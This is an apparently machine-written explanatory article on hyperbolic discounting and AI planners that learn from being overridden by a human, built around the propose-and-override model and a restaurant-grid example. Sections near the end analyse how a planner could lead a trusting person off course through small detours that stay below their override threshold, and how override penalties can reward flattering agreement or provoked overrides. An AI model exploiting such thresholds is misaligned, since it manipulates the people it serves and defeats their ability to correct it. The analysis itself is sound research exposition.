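# Hyperbolic discounting in a human partner, and AI planners that learn from being overridden

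## Hyperbolic discounting and the plans people abandon

Hyperbolic discounting is a pattern in how people value future rewards. A reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and much less over each further delay of the same length. Someone who discounts this way will sincerely make a plan, then abandon it when the time comes to act, even though they have learned nothing new. Economists have used the pattern to explain procrastination, overeating and low savings.

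If an AI system planning for such a person heads straight for the goal they named in the morning, they may take over halfway and do something else. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models this situation, using "centaur" to mean a human and a machine who act together as one decision-maker. At each step the machine, here called the planner, proposes an action. The person sees the proposal and either allows it or overrides it, replacing it with an action of their own and incurring some penalty. The planner cannot override the person, so it has to find proposals they will allow, and it starts without information about how steeply they discount.

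### How much a delayed reward counts

A discount function d(t) gives the weight a person puts now on a reward arriving after a delay of t steps. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) requires only that every weight lie between 0 and 1 and that d(0) = 1, so a reward received now counts in full. To value a plan, the person multiplies each reward by the weight for its delay and adds the results.

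Exponential discounting sets d(t) = λ^t, where λ is between 0 and 1. Hyperbolic discounting sets d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which falls more steeply when the discount rate k is larger. (Çelikok and colleagues write γ for k.) Skalse and Abate point to a large body of behavioural research in which the hyperbola describes people better than the exponential. The last column of the table below shows present bias, a simpler model in which a single factor β multiplies everything later than now. The parameter values in the table make all three forms agree at a delay of one step.

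| Delay t | Exponential, λ = 0.5 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 | Present bias, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.5 |

The exponential weight halves at every step, while the hyperbolic weight halves after the first step, again after two more, and again after another four.

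People abandon plans because the ratio between neighbouring discount weights changes with delay. Under exponential discounting, d(t)/d(t + 1) equals 1/λ at every delay, but under hyperbolic discounting it equals 1 + k/(1 + kt), which shrinks as t grows. With k = 1, a person wants double the reward to wait from today until tomorrow, but only 9 per cent more to wait from the tenth day to the eleventh.

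A standard example is a choice between $100 on one day and $110 on the next. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses it with k = 1. When the two dates are 30 and 31 days away, the $100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2, or 55, so the person takes the $100. This is a preference reversal. The two offers are worth the same when the $100 is nine days away, and the smaller sum is worth more from then on.

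### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans fixed

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) established that exponential discounting is the only form that never produces these reversals. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proved the corresponding result for an agent that acts in discrete time steps.

Rewards at delays t and t + 1 can be sized so that a person is exactly indifferent between them. The sizes then offset the weights d(t) and d(t + 1). After one step, the weights become d(t − 1) and d(t). If time alone cannot change the ranking, the person must still be indifferent, because if they now preferred either reward, a slight change in the sizes would have produced a reversal. The new pair of weights therefore has the same ratio as the old pair. Since this holds at every delay, each weight is the previous one times a constant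 λ, and starting from d(0) = 1 the weights can only be 1, λ, λ², λ³ and so on.

The result covers weights that depend only on the delay. Lattimore and Hutter also let the discount function change as the agent ages, which allows other consistent forms. For example, an agent that counts every reward in full up to a fixed date and ignores later ones also keeps to its plans.

Inconsistent planning can make an agent lose a lot of reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only two steps ahead. It can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows slightly with each step it waits. At the first step, the agent plans to collect at the second. At the second step, a slightly larger reward has come into range, so it puts off collecting again. It keeps doing this forever and never collects anything, while an exponential discounter in the same setting waits for a while and then collects.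 The two-step agent is an extreme case, and its discounting is not hyperbolic, but habitual procrastination works in a similar way.

### Present bias

Many economists prefer the simpler model in the last column of the table, which Laibson used to study saving in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). Its weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, a scheme that Phelps and Pollak had proposed in 1968 for altruism between generations. The factor δ is the ordinary exponential discount, and the factor β, which is below 1, applies once to everything later than now. Laibson called the scheme quasi-hyperbolic. It reproduces the steep early fall of the hyperbola and keeps most of the convenient algebra of exponential discounting. Viewed from today, the weight falls by a factor of δ between tomorrow and the day after, but once tomorrow arrives, it falls by βδ between the same two days. A person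 who planned to start saving tomorrow then prefers to spend for one more day.

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) introduced the term "present-biased preferences". Its example is a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes most people are apt to put the work off. If δ is 1, the February comparison is between 7β and 8β, so the person prefers the shorter job whatever the value of β. On 1 April the comparison is between 7 and 8β, so the person postpones if β is below 7/8.

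The two models differ in when the reversal happens. With present bias and δ = 1, a person changes their mind only once one of the options is immediate. A hyperbolic discounter can change it earlier, as with the $100 that becomes the preferred option nine days before it is due. So when a planner is travelling with someone towards a tempting shop, the person's preference may reverse several steps before they reach the door.

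### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate work through a reversal in a small example, which also introduces the vocabulary of sequential decisions. A *state* is a situation a person can be in, and an *action* is something they can do there. Actions bring rewards, which may be negative, and lead to new states. Together these form a Markov decision process. (If the decision-maker cannot fully observe the state, it is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the abbreviation in the title of the paper by Çelikok and colleagues.) A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state.

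In the gym example the person begins without a membership, and can buy one for a reward of −1 or go home for 0. A person who has bought it can exercise, at −16, or go home. After exercising, the person enjoys the benefits, at +30, and the episode ends. The discount function is hyperbolic with k = 1. At the start, the full plan is worth

−1 + (−16)/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = +1,

which beats going home. Once the person has paid for the membership, exercising is worth

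−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1,

and now going home is better. Nothing about the gym has changed. The effort has moved from a weight of 1/2 to a weight of 1, which doubles it, while the benefit has moved from 1/3 to 1/2 and grown by only half.

If k is below 0.875, exercising still looks worthwhile after the purchase, and the person carries out the plan. If k is above roughly 1.59, the plan looks bad from the outset. People between these values find the plan attractive enough to buy the membership, but abandon it when they face the effort of exercising. An exponential discounter never buys a membership and then abandons it. For them, the full plan is worth −1 + λ(30λ − 16), which can be positive only if 30λ − 16, the value of exercising after the purchase, is also positive. They buy and exercise if λ is above about 0.59, and otherwise do neither.

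### Naive, sophisticated and resolute people

Knowing k is not enough to predict what a person will do, because people whose preferences shift over time differ in whether they foresee the shift and whether they give in to it. O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish people who are naive about their future preferences from those who are sophisticated about them. Skalse and Abate formally define both types and add a third, the resolute type.

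A naive person works out the best plan from their current state, takes its first action, and repeats this in the next state, without considering that the later calculation may come out differently. In the gym example, they buy the membership and then go home. A sophisticated person correctly predicts their own later choices and picks the best action given those choices. They foresee that they would not exercise, so they do not buy. A resolute person chooses the plan that looks best at the start and follows it even if their preferences change, so they buy and exercise. The undiscounted rewards add up to −1 for the naive person, 0 for the sophisticated person and 13 for the resolute person.

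In reinforcement learning, an action's *Q-value* is the discounted reward a person expects from taking it now and following some policy afterwards. Naive and sophisticated people can value the same action differently because they expect to follow different policies. A naive person assumes that they will exercise after the purchase and puts the Q-value of buying at +1, while a sophisticated person knows that they will go home and puts it at −1. Skalse and Abate prove that the three types coincide under exponential discounting, which is why textbooks that assume it can refer to *the* optimal policy.

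Simulating these people involves two technical complications. Hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum over an infinite future is infinite, so Skalse and Abate mostly restrict themselves to processes that are certain to end. Also, while naive and sophisticated people can decide from the current state alone, a resolute policy may need to track elapsed time, because the right action in a state can depend on how long the person took to get there.

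Foresight does not always help, as O'Donoghue and Rabin show with a pair of examples about a cinema, using β = 1/2 and no other discounting. The films on four successive Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. In the first example, a person must miss one film to write a report, whose reward comes later and is the same whenever they write it. A person with no present bias would miss the first film. The naive person compares a loss of 3 now with half of 5 next week, and waits. They wait again when comparing 5 with half of 8, and then 8 with half of 13, so they miss the best film. The sophisticated person foresees that they would wait in week three, so in week two they compare a loss of 5 with half of 13. They write the report that week, after putting it off only once.

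In the second example, the person has a coupon for just one film. Someone without present bias waits for the best one. The naive person intends to do the same but gives in a week early and takes the film worth 8. The sophisticated person does worst because, when the reward is immediate, correctly expecting to give in later is a reason to give in now. They know they would give in during week three, so they see no point in passing up the film worth 5 in week two, since half of 8 is only 4. Because they also foresee giving in during week two, they take the film worth 3 in week one.

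O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that an arbitrarily small present bias can severely harm naive people when costs are immediate and sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. This is compatible with a bound proved by Lattimore and Hutter, under which an agent whose discounting is nearly consistent loses little, judged from the start. Their bound adds up the changes in the agent's weights from each step to the next, and over a long enough stretch, many small changes make a large total.

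O'Donoghue and Rabin see elements of both naivety and sophistication in real people. People sign up for arrangements that restrict their own later choices, which a naive person would have no reason to do, yet they keep predicting willpower that they then fail to show.

### The restaurant grid

Work on planners for inconsistent people relies heavily on an example introduced by Evans and colleagues. A person walks through a grid of streets looking for a meal. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop, one of them beside the shortest route to the café. Alice, who is naive, takes that route but goes into the doughnut shop when she gets close to it. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she predicts that she would do the same on that route and takes a longer one that avoids the shop. Without the longer route, Beth would either go straight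 to the doughnut branch nearer her starting point or, if she valued the café enough, correctly expect to walk past the doughnuts.

Çelikok and colleagues adapted the grid for a person with a planner. The café becomes a vegan restaurant, which the person likes best, followed by doughnuts and then noodles. Three paths matter:

- The direct route is the shortest way to the vegan restaurant and passes close to a doughnut shop.
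- The doughnut stop begins along the same streets and ends in that shop, to the person's later regret.
- The detour also reaches the vegan restaurant, keeps away from the shop, and takes two steps more than the direct route.

Evans and colleagues split each restaurant's reward into one part received on arrival and another received one step later, so an option can be especially tempting when it is close. Çelikok and colleagues keep this split. Their vegan meal gives −10 on entry and +20 on the next step, so the unpleasant part comes first, as it does with the gym.

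Suppose the person has asked a self-driving car to take them to the nearest vegan restaurant. A planner that discounts exponentially will propose the direct route, and the person will take the wheel near the doughnut shop. A planner that predicts this can turn on to the detour earlier, while the shop is still some way off. The detour adds only two steps, so the person may decide that overriding it is not worth the effort.

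### Learning from what a person does

The planner needs an estimate of k to do this, and it gets one by Bayesian updating. It starts with a prior, which is a list of candidate values with a probability for each. After seeing the person act, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of that action if that candidate were the true value, then rescales the results so that they add to 1.

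In the gym example, suppose a naive person's k is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2, and that, for now, people always choose what they value most. The person buys a membership. Someone with k = 2 would not have bought one, so 0.5 and 1 remain, equally likely. The person then goes home without exercising. Someone with k = 0.5 would have stayed, because exercising is worth −16 + 30/1.5 = +4 to them, so only k = 1 remains.

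Real choices are noisier than that. Evans and colleagues make the probability of an action proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the value of the action and α sets the amount of noise. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. With α = 1, a person with k = 1 skips the exercise about 73 per cent of the time, and a person with k = 0.5 about 2 per cent. If the two values of k start out equally likely, one skipped session raises the probability of k = 1 from 50 to about 98 per cent. Evans and colleagues apply the same rule to several unknowns at once, including what the person values, how steeply they discount, how noisy their choices are and whether they are naive or sophisticated.

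The last of these can change how a planner interprets everything else. A sophisticated person with k = 1 never buys the membership, and neither does anyone with k = 2, so a planner that sees somebody walk past the gym cannot tell from this alone whether they discount very steeply or discount less steeply but foresee their own change of mind.

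## The theory of a planner that can be overridden

A planner that makes proposals chooses what the person reacts to, unlike someone who only watches people pass a gym. Each reaction is evidence about the person. Çelikok and colleagues built their model around this exchange of proposals and reactions. It covers several kinds of disagreement between a person and a machine, including disagreement about how likely an accident is. In the restaurant grid, the person and the machine have the same map and the same rewards, and differ only in how they discount future rewards.

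### One step of the interaction

At each step, the person either does nothing, which lets the planner's proposed action go ahead, or substitutes another action and incurs the override cost c. Both then observe which action took place. Only one action per step affects the world, so the person could still carry out the task alone.

The person has the advantage of moving second. They see the proposal before deciding, while the planner has to predict their reaction and finds out afterwards whether the prediction was right. However, the person cannot see what the planner's policy would propose at later steps.

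The cost c represents whatever made the person want to delegate, such as the effort of taking the wheel. The person incurs it immediately and so does not discount it. Someone with a very high c leaves everything to the machine, and someone with a very low c hardly uses it. The rules allow a person to override at every step. Çelikok and colleagues required that the planner never close off an option, so they set aside remedies from behavioural economics that work by removing the tempting choice.

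The planner's own reward is the task reward minus a penalty for each override. The designer sets this penalty, written c_m here, which is separate from c. The designer of a self-driving car would probably make it positive, so that the planner avoids forcing the passenger to take control. Çelikok and colleagues suggest that the designer of an autonomous aircraft might instead reward the planner for safely triggering an override when the operator's attention drifts.

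Under propose-and-override, an inattentive person gets whatever the planner chose. Other models of assistance have different defaults. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), the assistant recommends and the person still has to act. *More Than Irrational* (2025) penalizes the AI for each intervention but not for not intervening.

### When a machine-optimistic person overrides

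To predict an override, the planner needs to know what the person expects to happen after the current step. Çelikok and colleagues assume a *machine-optimistic* person, who believes that from the next step on the planner will act exactly as they would. They justify this by arguing that people commonly use optimism as a shortcut when a full prediction would be too hard.

Let Q(a) be the person's present value of taking action a now and following their own best plan afterwards. Let a* be the action with the highest Q, and let a_m be the planner's proposal. If the person lets the proposal pass, a_m happens and then, they believe, everything goes their way, so passing is worth Q(a_m). Overriding with some action a is worth Q(a) − c, with the same happy continuation. Because c is the same whichever action they substitute, the best substitute is a*. The person therefore overrides exactly when

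Q(a*) − c > Q(a_m), or equivalently Q(a*) − Q(a_m) > c.

The left side of the second inequality is the value gap. If the planner proposes a*, the gap is zero and the person does not override it. The calculation leaves out later override costs because a machine-optimistic person expects never to incur them.

The published proof writes the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. For a hyperbolic discounter, that second value has to be calculated with today's weights, even though the person will apply different weights on reaching that state. In the gym example with k = 1, buying the membership is worth +1 at the start, but the plan to exercise is worth −1 once the person has paid. The fee of −1 plus any positive multiple of −1 is negative, so it can't equal +1. Today's weights instead value the rest of the plan at −16/2 + 30/3 = +2, which gives the correct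 total of −1 + 2 = +1. The override rule still holds with this correction, because it only compares options as the person values them at one moment. However, the correction means that the machine-optimistic person in this application is also naive, since they expect to go on wanting their present plan.

### The two routes in numbers

A calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how a planner can use the rule. As before, the vegan meal gives rewards of −10 and then +20. Doughnuts give +10 and then −10. The person has k = 2, so a reward after t steps has a weight of 1/(1 + 2t).

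At the fork beside the doughnut shop, the doughnut rewards are one and two steps away, and the vegan rewards are three and four steps away. The doughnuts are worth 10/3 − 10/5 = 1.33, and the vegan meal is worth −10/7 + 20/9 = 0.79. If the planner proposes continuing towards the vegan restaurant, the gap is 0.54.

Four steps earlier, the doughnuts are worth 10/11 − 10/13 = 0.14 and the vegan meal −10/15 + 20/17 = 0.51, so the person prefers the vegan meal. A detour two steps longer moves the meal's rewards to delays 9 and 10, which lowers its value by 0.08 to −10/19 + 20/21 = 0.43. For any c between 0.08 and 0.54, the person will override the direct route at the fork but accept the detour.

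A patient person, with k = 0.1, reacts differently:

| Person | Proposal | Value of the person's own best option | Value of the proposal | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | direct route, at the fork | 1.33 (doughnuts) | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| k = 2 | detour, four steps earlier | 0.51 (direct route) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| k = 0.1 | direct route, at the fork | 6.59 (direct route) | 6.59 | 0 |
| k = 0.1 | detour, four steps earlier | 5.23 (direct route) | 4.74 | 0.49 |

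The patient person would not have stopped for doughnuts anyway, and they lose much more from two wasted steps because they put a high present value on the meal at the end. They override the detour unless c is at least 0.49. A planner that sends everyone on the detour therefore annoys the people who didn't need help.

The planner also does best to suggest the detour early, while the person still agrees with it about where to eat. For the person with k = 2, the gap for a detour two steps longer is 0.08. It would be 0.14 if the streets allowed them to turn off one step before the fork, and 0.70 at the fork itself, where they already want the doughnuts.

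For the plan to work, the person must also stay on the detour. In the grid, a step off the direct route is a step away from the restaurant, and turning back takes as long as going on, so the person gains nothing by returning to the direct route. The vegan meal remains attractive up to the last decision, one step before the door, when it is worth −10/3 + 20/5 = 0.67. If the detour stays at least three steps from any doughnut shop, doughnuts are never worth more than 0.32 along the way, which is always less than the vegan meal is worth.

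### Planning without knowing k or c

If the planner knew k and c, it could look up the person's reaction to every proposal and choose the best route they would accept. It knows neither at the start, so Çelikok and colleagues treat its task as a Bayes-adaptive POMDP.

In an ordinary POMDP, part of the state is hidden, so the decision-maker keeps a *belief*, a probability for each state it might be in. It updates the belief after every action and observation, and uses it to choose actions. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) point out in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* that this framework assumes the decision-maker knows how the environment works, including how likely each action is to lead to each state. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007) dropped that requirement in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* by treating the unknown workings as another hidden part of the state. They extended an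 idea that *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Duff, who had applied it to environments with fully visible states.

Because the unknowns are part of the state, the planner needs no separate procedure for learning. When it values an informative action, it counts the higher rewards that better beliefs will bring later. The best policy for this enlarged problem is *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no other policy earns more on average over the prior. In the restaurant grid, the hidden part of the state is the pair (k, c). The person's reaction determines which action takes place, so uncertainty about the person is uncertainty about what a proposal will lead to.

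A second example shows why a planner might deliberately propose something likely to go badly. Suppose the planner is given c = 0.5 and assigns equal probability to k = 0.1 and k = 2. A person with either k accepts the detour, but only a person with k = 2 overrides the direct route. The planner scores a vegan meal as 10 and doughnuts as 0, and subtracts 1 for the time lost on a detour and 1 for an override.

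The detour earns 9 with either person and gives no information about k. The direct route earns 10 with the patient person and −1 with the other, an average of 4.5, but it shows the planner which person it has. For a single trip, the detour is better. Over N trips, always taking the detour earns 9N. A planner that tries the direct route once and then uses the best route for that person earns 10N with the patient person and 9N − 10 with the other, an average of 9.5N − 5. Testing is therefore better on average if there are more than ten trips. A Bayes-optimal planner includes this calculation when it chooses a route, so with the same prior it may take the detour with a visitor, who will make only a few trips, but test the direct route with a commuter, who will make many.

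### How the planner computes its proposals

In Ross and colleagues' original formulation, the planner learns by counting. Each time an action in some state leads to a particular next state and observation, the count for that combination goes up by one. The estimated probability is that count divided by the total for that state and action. Katt and colleagues note that the number of counts grows with the square of the number of states. A planner that learned about a person this way would have to learn separately at every street corner how that person reacts to every proposal.

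Çelikok and colleagues put the prior on the person's discount rate and override cost instead. An override at one corner then changes the planner's predictions for all the others, which makes learning much faster. But the planner can only choose among its candidates, so if no hyperbolic discount rate k fits the person's behaviour, it will settle on whichever k imitates them best.

An exact solution is infeasible even with two unknowns, so the planner simulates possible futures and averages the results. It uses a version of the tree search that Katt and colleagues developed for Bayes-adaptive problems. Each simulation draws one candidate from the current belief, then follows a possible sequence of proposals and reactions. The search runs more simulations of proposals that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. After a set number of simulations, the planner makes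 the proposal with the highest average result.

The planner keeps the same candidate throughout a simulation. For example, it predicts how a person with k = 2 and c = 0.3 would react all the way to the restaurant, then repeats this with another pair. Katt and colleagues call this *root sampling* of the model and prove that, as the number of simulations grows, it converges to the same solution as the slower method of updating the counts inside every simulation.

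Because the modelled person follows the override rule exactly, each real reaction either fits a candidate pair or rules it out. If the person lets the detour pass, the planner removes every pair whose gap exceeds c. If they override, it removes every pair whose gap is at most c, along with any that predict a different replacement action. There are infinitely many pairs, but a finite grid allows only finitely many patterns of reaction, so the planner can work with a finite list of candidates and calculate their reactions in advance. Many pairs therefore cannot be told apart by the person's behaviour. With k = 2, for instance, c = 0.2 and c = 0.4 lead to the same reactions to both proposals in the example.

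### An earlier planner that commits to its whole policy

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) describes a close predecessor of the propose-and-override arrangement, called a *c-intervention game*. The person can take a null action, which has no effect, or any other action, which replaces the planner's and makes both sides lose an amount of reward that may depend on the state. The person and the planner have the same rewards and discount them in the same way, but disagree about probabilities. One example is a driver who overestimates the risk of an accident in the faster lanes of a motorway, and so takes over from the AI to move into a slower lane than is best.

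Their planner announces its entire policy at the start. The person works out the best response to the whole policy, using their own mistaken probabilities. The planner knows those probabilities exactly and chooses its policy with that response in mind. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the planner as leader. Commitment gives the planner another way to influence the person, because what the person does now depends on what they know the planner will do later. Promises and threats about later steps have no effect on a machine-optimistic person, who always expects to get their way from the next step on.

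Commitment also makes the planner's problem harder, because the best action may depend on which states the pair visited earlier as well as on the current one. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2017) shows that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The paper uses an approximation that works backwards from the last step. At each state, it finds the best mixture of planner actions that would lead the person to take each possible action, then picks the best of these combinations. One referee objected, in the reviews NIPS published with the paper, that this method has no guarantee on how far its result falls short of the best.

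Another referee could not tell whether the paper's bounds were informative, and that doubt was reasonable for at least one of them. Under that bound, the planner loses at most 2D/(1 − λ)² by wrongly assuming that the person's probabilities are correct. Here D is the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the person's probabilities and the correct ones, and λ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.95, the value used in the simulations, the bound is 800D. The most anyone could earn under those conditions is 1/(1 − λ) = 20, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.025, and D can be as large as 2.

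The simulations give better reason to model the person. Dimitrakakis and colleagues compared a planner that accounted for the person's error with one that assumed the person made none, in the motorway task and in a task of gathering food while maintaining a shelter. The planner that accounted for the error did considerably better. When the penalty for overriding was small, the other planner did worse than the person acting alone, because the person kept overriding it. The pair ended up following the person's policy anyway and also incurred the penalties for overriding.

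Çelikok and colleagues kept the override cost and dropped the other two conditions. Their planner does not know the person's model or c in advance, and the person responds to one proposal at a time. This suits the car better, since a passenger can see that the car is about to turn left but cannot inspect its policy. *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the 2017 work, found in simulation that a planner could be useful even when its beliefs about the person were inaccurate.

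### What optimism about the machine allows

Machine-optimism makes the override rule simple, but it also makes the modelled person easy to lead astray. Suppose the person with k = 2 is again four steps before the fork, and c is 0.1. The planner proposes a step away from the restaurant, and the person allows it because the gap is only 0.08. The planner proposes another, and they allow that too because the gap is now 0.07. Together, the two steps add four steps to the journey. If the person could have compared the longer journey with the direct one at the outset, the gap would have been 0.14, which is more than c, and they would have overridden the planner.

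The problem worsens with each further step away, because the restaurant moves into a flatter part of the hyperbola, where two extra steps matter less and the gap shrinks. A planner could lead this person away from the restaurant indefinitely, and at every step the person would expect it to turn round. Real passengers would presumably notice after a street or two. Under the 2017 arrangement they would know from the start, because the planner would have had to announce the route.

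The planner in the restaurant grid has no reason to do this, because its goal is also the vegan meal. But any protection an override gives a machine-optimistic person applies to single proposals, and it is weak against a planner with other goals or a mistaken map. The override rule also does not settle the moral question of whether even a well-meant detour is manipulation.

### What changes if c varies

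Çelikok and colleagues set the cost c to a constant in their simulations, but the derivation requires only that subtracting it leave the person's favourite action unchanged. The cost can vary with the situation, as long as it is the same for every action the person might substitute. The condition can fail if a gentle correction is easier than a sharp turn. The person may then settle for the gentle correction, and the planner will draw the wrong conclusion about what they wanted.

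If the cost c varies from place to place, the rule still holds, but a planner that assumes c is constant can go wrong. In the example, the detour needs a c of at least 0.08 where the planner proposes it, and the direct route needs 0.54 at the fork. A person who is absorbed in a phone call at the first point and has their hands near the wheel at the second has a different c at each, so the planner can't apply what it learns about c at one point to the other.

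The constant c also matters more when the rewards are far away. The person's values shrink with distance, and so do the gaps between them, but c stays the same because the person would incur it immediately. Thirty steps from the restaurant, a person with k = 2 puts the loss from a two-step detour below 0.01. So with any positive c, the person will accept the detour if the planner proposes it far enough ahead. This seems plausible if c is the physical effort of grabbing a wheel. It is less plausible for someone who resents interference on principle, because their resentment at letting the planner decide does not depend on how far away the restaurant is.

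### People who learn about the planner

Neither model includes a person who learns along the way. Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe their person's best response as the result of adaptation that has already happened. The machine-optimistic person never adapts, so each detour surprises them as much as the first.

Someone who understood that the planner was learning from their reactions would have reason to override strategically. In the example with repeated trips, c is 0.5 and the patient person accepts the detour because its gap is only 0.49. They would lose 0.01 on a trip by overriding once. If the planner then offered the direct route from that point on, the gain on later trips would soon outweigh that loss.

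The planner might not respond that way. It gave all its probability to c being 0.5 and k being either 0.1 or 2, and a person with either pair of values would never override the detour. The override therefore has probability zero under both candidates, so both are eliminated and Bayes' rule no longer gives an answer. Çelikok and colleagues allow for replenishing the list with slightly altered candidates. A noisy choice rule like the one Evans and colleagues use would also help, since it makes an unexpected override improbable instead of impossible.

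In a fuller treatment, the person and the planner would model each other, which leads to beliefs about beliefs without end. Çelikok and colleagues avoid this by considering each side separately and assuming that each has a good enough model of the other. They point to experiments in which people did not carry such reasoning very far, and argue that a planner could handle a fixed number of levels of belief. They leave people who learn, and planners that explain their proposals, to future work.

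### When the two see different things

In the restaurant grid, the planner and the person always know where they are. If part of the state is hidden, they can have the same rewards and still disagree about what to do because they hold different beliefs. Çelikok and colleagues call this the *belief alignment problem* and illustrate it with a rover that collects rock samples. The rover earns a reward for good rocks and a penalty for bad ones, and its sensor becomes less reliable with distance. The sensor still works well from far away, and the planner models this correctly, but the person believes it is almost useless unless the rover is on top of the rock.

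The efficient plan is to measure every rock from the starting corner and then fetch the good ones. The person overrides it, preferring to drive to each rock and measure it there. Measuring from somewhat closer may fail as well, because a good reading from a distance is enough evidence for the planner but hardly changes the belief of the person, who still refuses to collect the rock. The planner could repeat the measurement until the person was convinced, but this might take longer than driving to every rock.

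Çelikok and colleagues prove a bound on how far apart the two beliefs can be, on average, after each step. The beliefs can move closer through randomness in how the world changes, which gradually reduces the influence of what each side believed before, or through informative observations. The rover's world changes predictably and driving does not affect the rocks, so only measuring can bring the beliefs closer, and measuring takes time. Similarly, if a passenger doubted that the vegan restaurant was open, the planner could know their k exactly and still fail to get them to accept the detour.

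### What a penalty on overrides rewards

A positive c_m gives the planner a reason to make proposals the person will accept. This can work well when the person is right and the planner is wrong. In a simulation by Çelikok and colleagues with the roles reversed in this way, overrides led the planner to do what the person would have done. The planner learned what the person would reject and stopped proposing it, but it did not correct its mistaken model of the task.

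The planner has the same incentive when the person is about to do something they will regret. Suppose k is 2 and c is below 0.08, so that the person overrides both the direct route and the detour and ends up with doughnuts whatever the planner does. The planner earns 0 if it proposes the doughnuts, and 0 minus the penalty if it proposes the vegan restaurant. The penalty therefore makes it propose the doughnuts, because it rewards agreement whether or not the person's choice is good.

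A large penalty can also prevent the planner from discovering that the person was right. In the example with repeated trips, testing the direct route is worthwhile only if more than 9 + c_m trips lie ahead. That threshold is ten trips when the penalty c_m is 1, and 29 when it is 20. Otherwise a patient passenger, who should have had the direct route from the start, keeps getting the detour. They do not complain, because the gap of 0.49 is just below their cost of 0.5.

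An absence of overrides is therefore weak evidence that the planner is doing well. A person tolerates any proposal whose gap is at most c, and small losses can accumulate. For someone who does not discount at all, twenty proposals that each leave them just under 0.5 worse off would add up to a loss of nearly 10, the full value of the vegan meal, without one override in the whole journey.

Making c_m negative, as in the aircraft case, causes the opposite problem. If the planner gains 1 from each override, it gets 10 by proposing the direct route to the patient person and 11 by proposing the detour, because the person overrides the detour and they reach the restaurant by the direct route anyway. The planner then has an incentive to deliberately propose the wrong route on every trip, and the person, whose c is 0.3, loses that much each time they reject it.

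## What choices reveal about a person's discount rate

A person's choices depend on their discount rate k, but also on what they value, what they believe, whether they foresee their own changes of mind and how carelessly they choose. Evans and colleagues showed how to estimate all of these together from a few walks through the restaurant grid. Their observer only watches, but the same reasoning works for a planner that makes proposals. Both are limited because people with very different values can behave identically.

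### Predicting what a person will do

The method starts with a model that turns a person's characteristics into probabilities of actions. Evans and colleagues define the value of taking action a in state s, at a moment d steps from now, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

Here U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the person expects to take there. When the person acts, d is 0, and they choose each action with probability proportional to e^(α·EU).

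Naive and sophisticated people differ only in how they predict a′. A naive person predicts it using a delay of d + 1, as if they would still have today's weights when they reached that step. A sophisticated person uses a delay of 0, because the step will be immediate by then. Both use today's weights to value whatever they predict.

In the gym example, take k = 1 and α = 1. Seen from the start, exercising after the purchase is worth +2, and going home is worth 0. A naive person expects to use those same values when choosing later, so they estimate an 88 per cent chance of exercising and value buying at −1 + 0.88 × 2 = +0.76. A sophisticated person knows that exercising will be worth −1 when the time comes, so they estimate a 27 per cent chance and value buying at −1 + 0.27 × 2 = −0.46.

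The naive person therefore buys a membership 68 per cent of the time and the sophisticated person 39 per cent. If an observer initially thinks the two types equally likely, one purchase raises the probability of naivety to 64 per cent. If the person then skips the session, the observer learns nothing more about their type, because both types skip it 73 per cent of the time, so the evidence of foresight comes from choices made before the temptation arrives.

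### Working backwards from one walk

Evans and colleagues run the model in reverse to infer five unknowns about a person from an observed walk: the value they place on each restaurant, their beliefs about which restaurants are open, k, α, and their type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting). They give each unknown a uniform prior over a limited range, divide the continuous ones into a grid, and calculate the probability of the walk for every combination. They wrote the model in WebPPL, a programming language that does this inference automatically, so a researcher can replace hyperbolic discounting with another bias by changing a few lines.

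Alice sets out for the vegetarian café but stops for doughnuts on the way, at the branch further from her starting point. This would make little sense if she had wanted doughnuts all along. Under the model, the likely explanations are that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop.

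The restaurant numbers used earlier show how this constraint depends on k. Doughnuts again give +10 and then −10, and the vegan meal gives −10 and then an unknown reward v. A naive person who makes no errors prefers the vegan meal four steps before the fork and the doughnuts at the fork. That is possible only for certain values of v:

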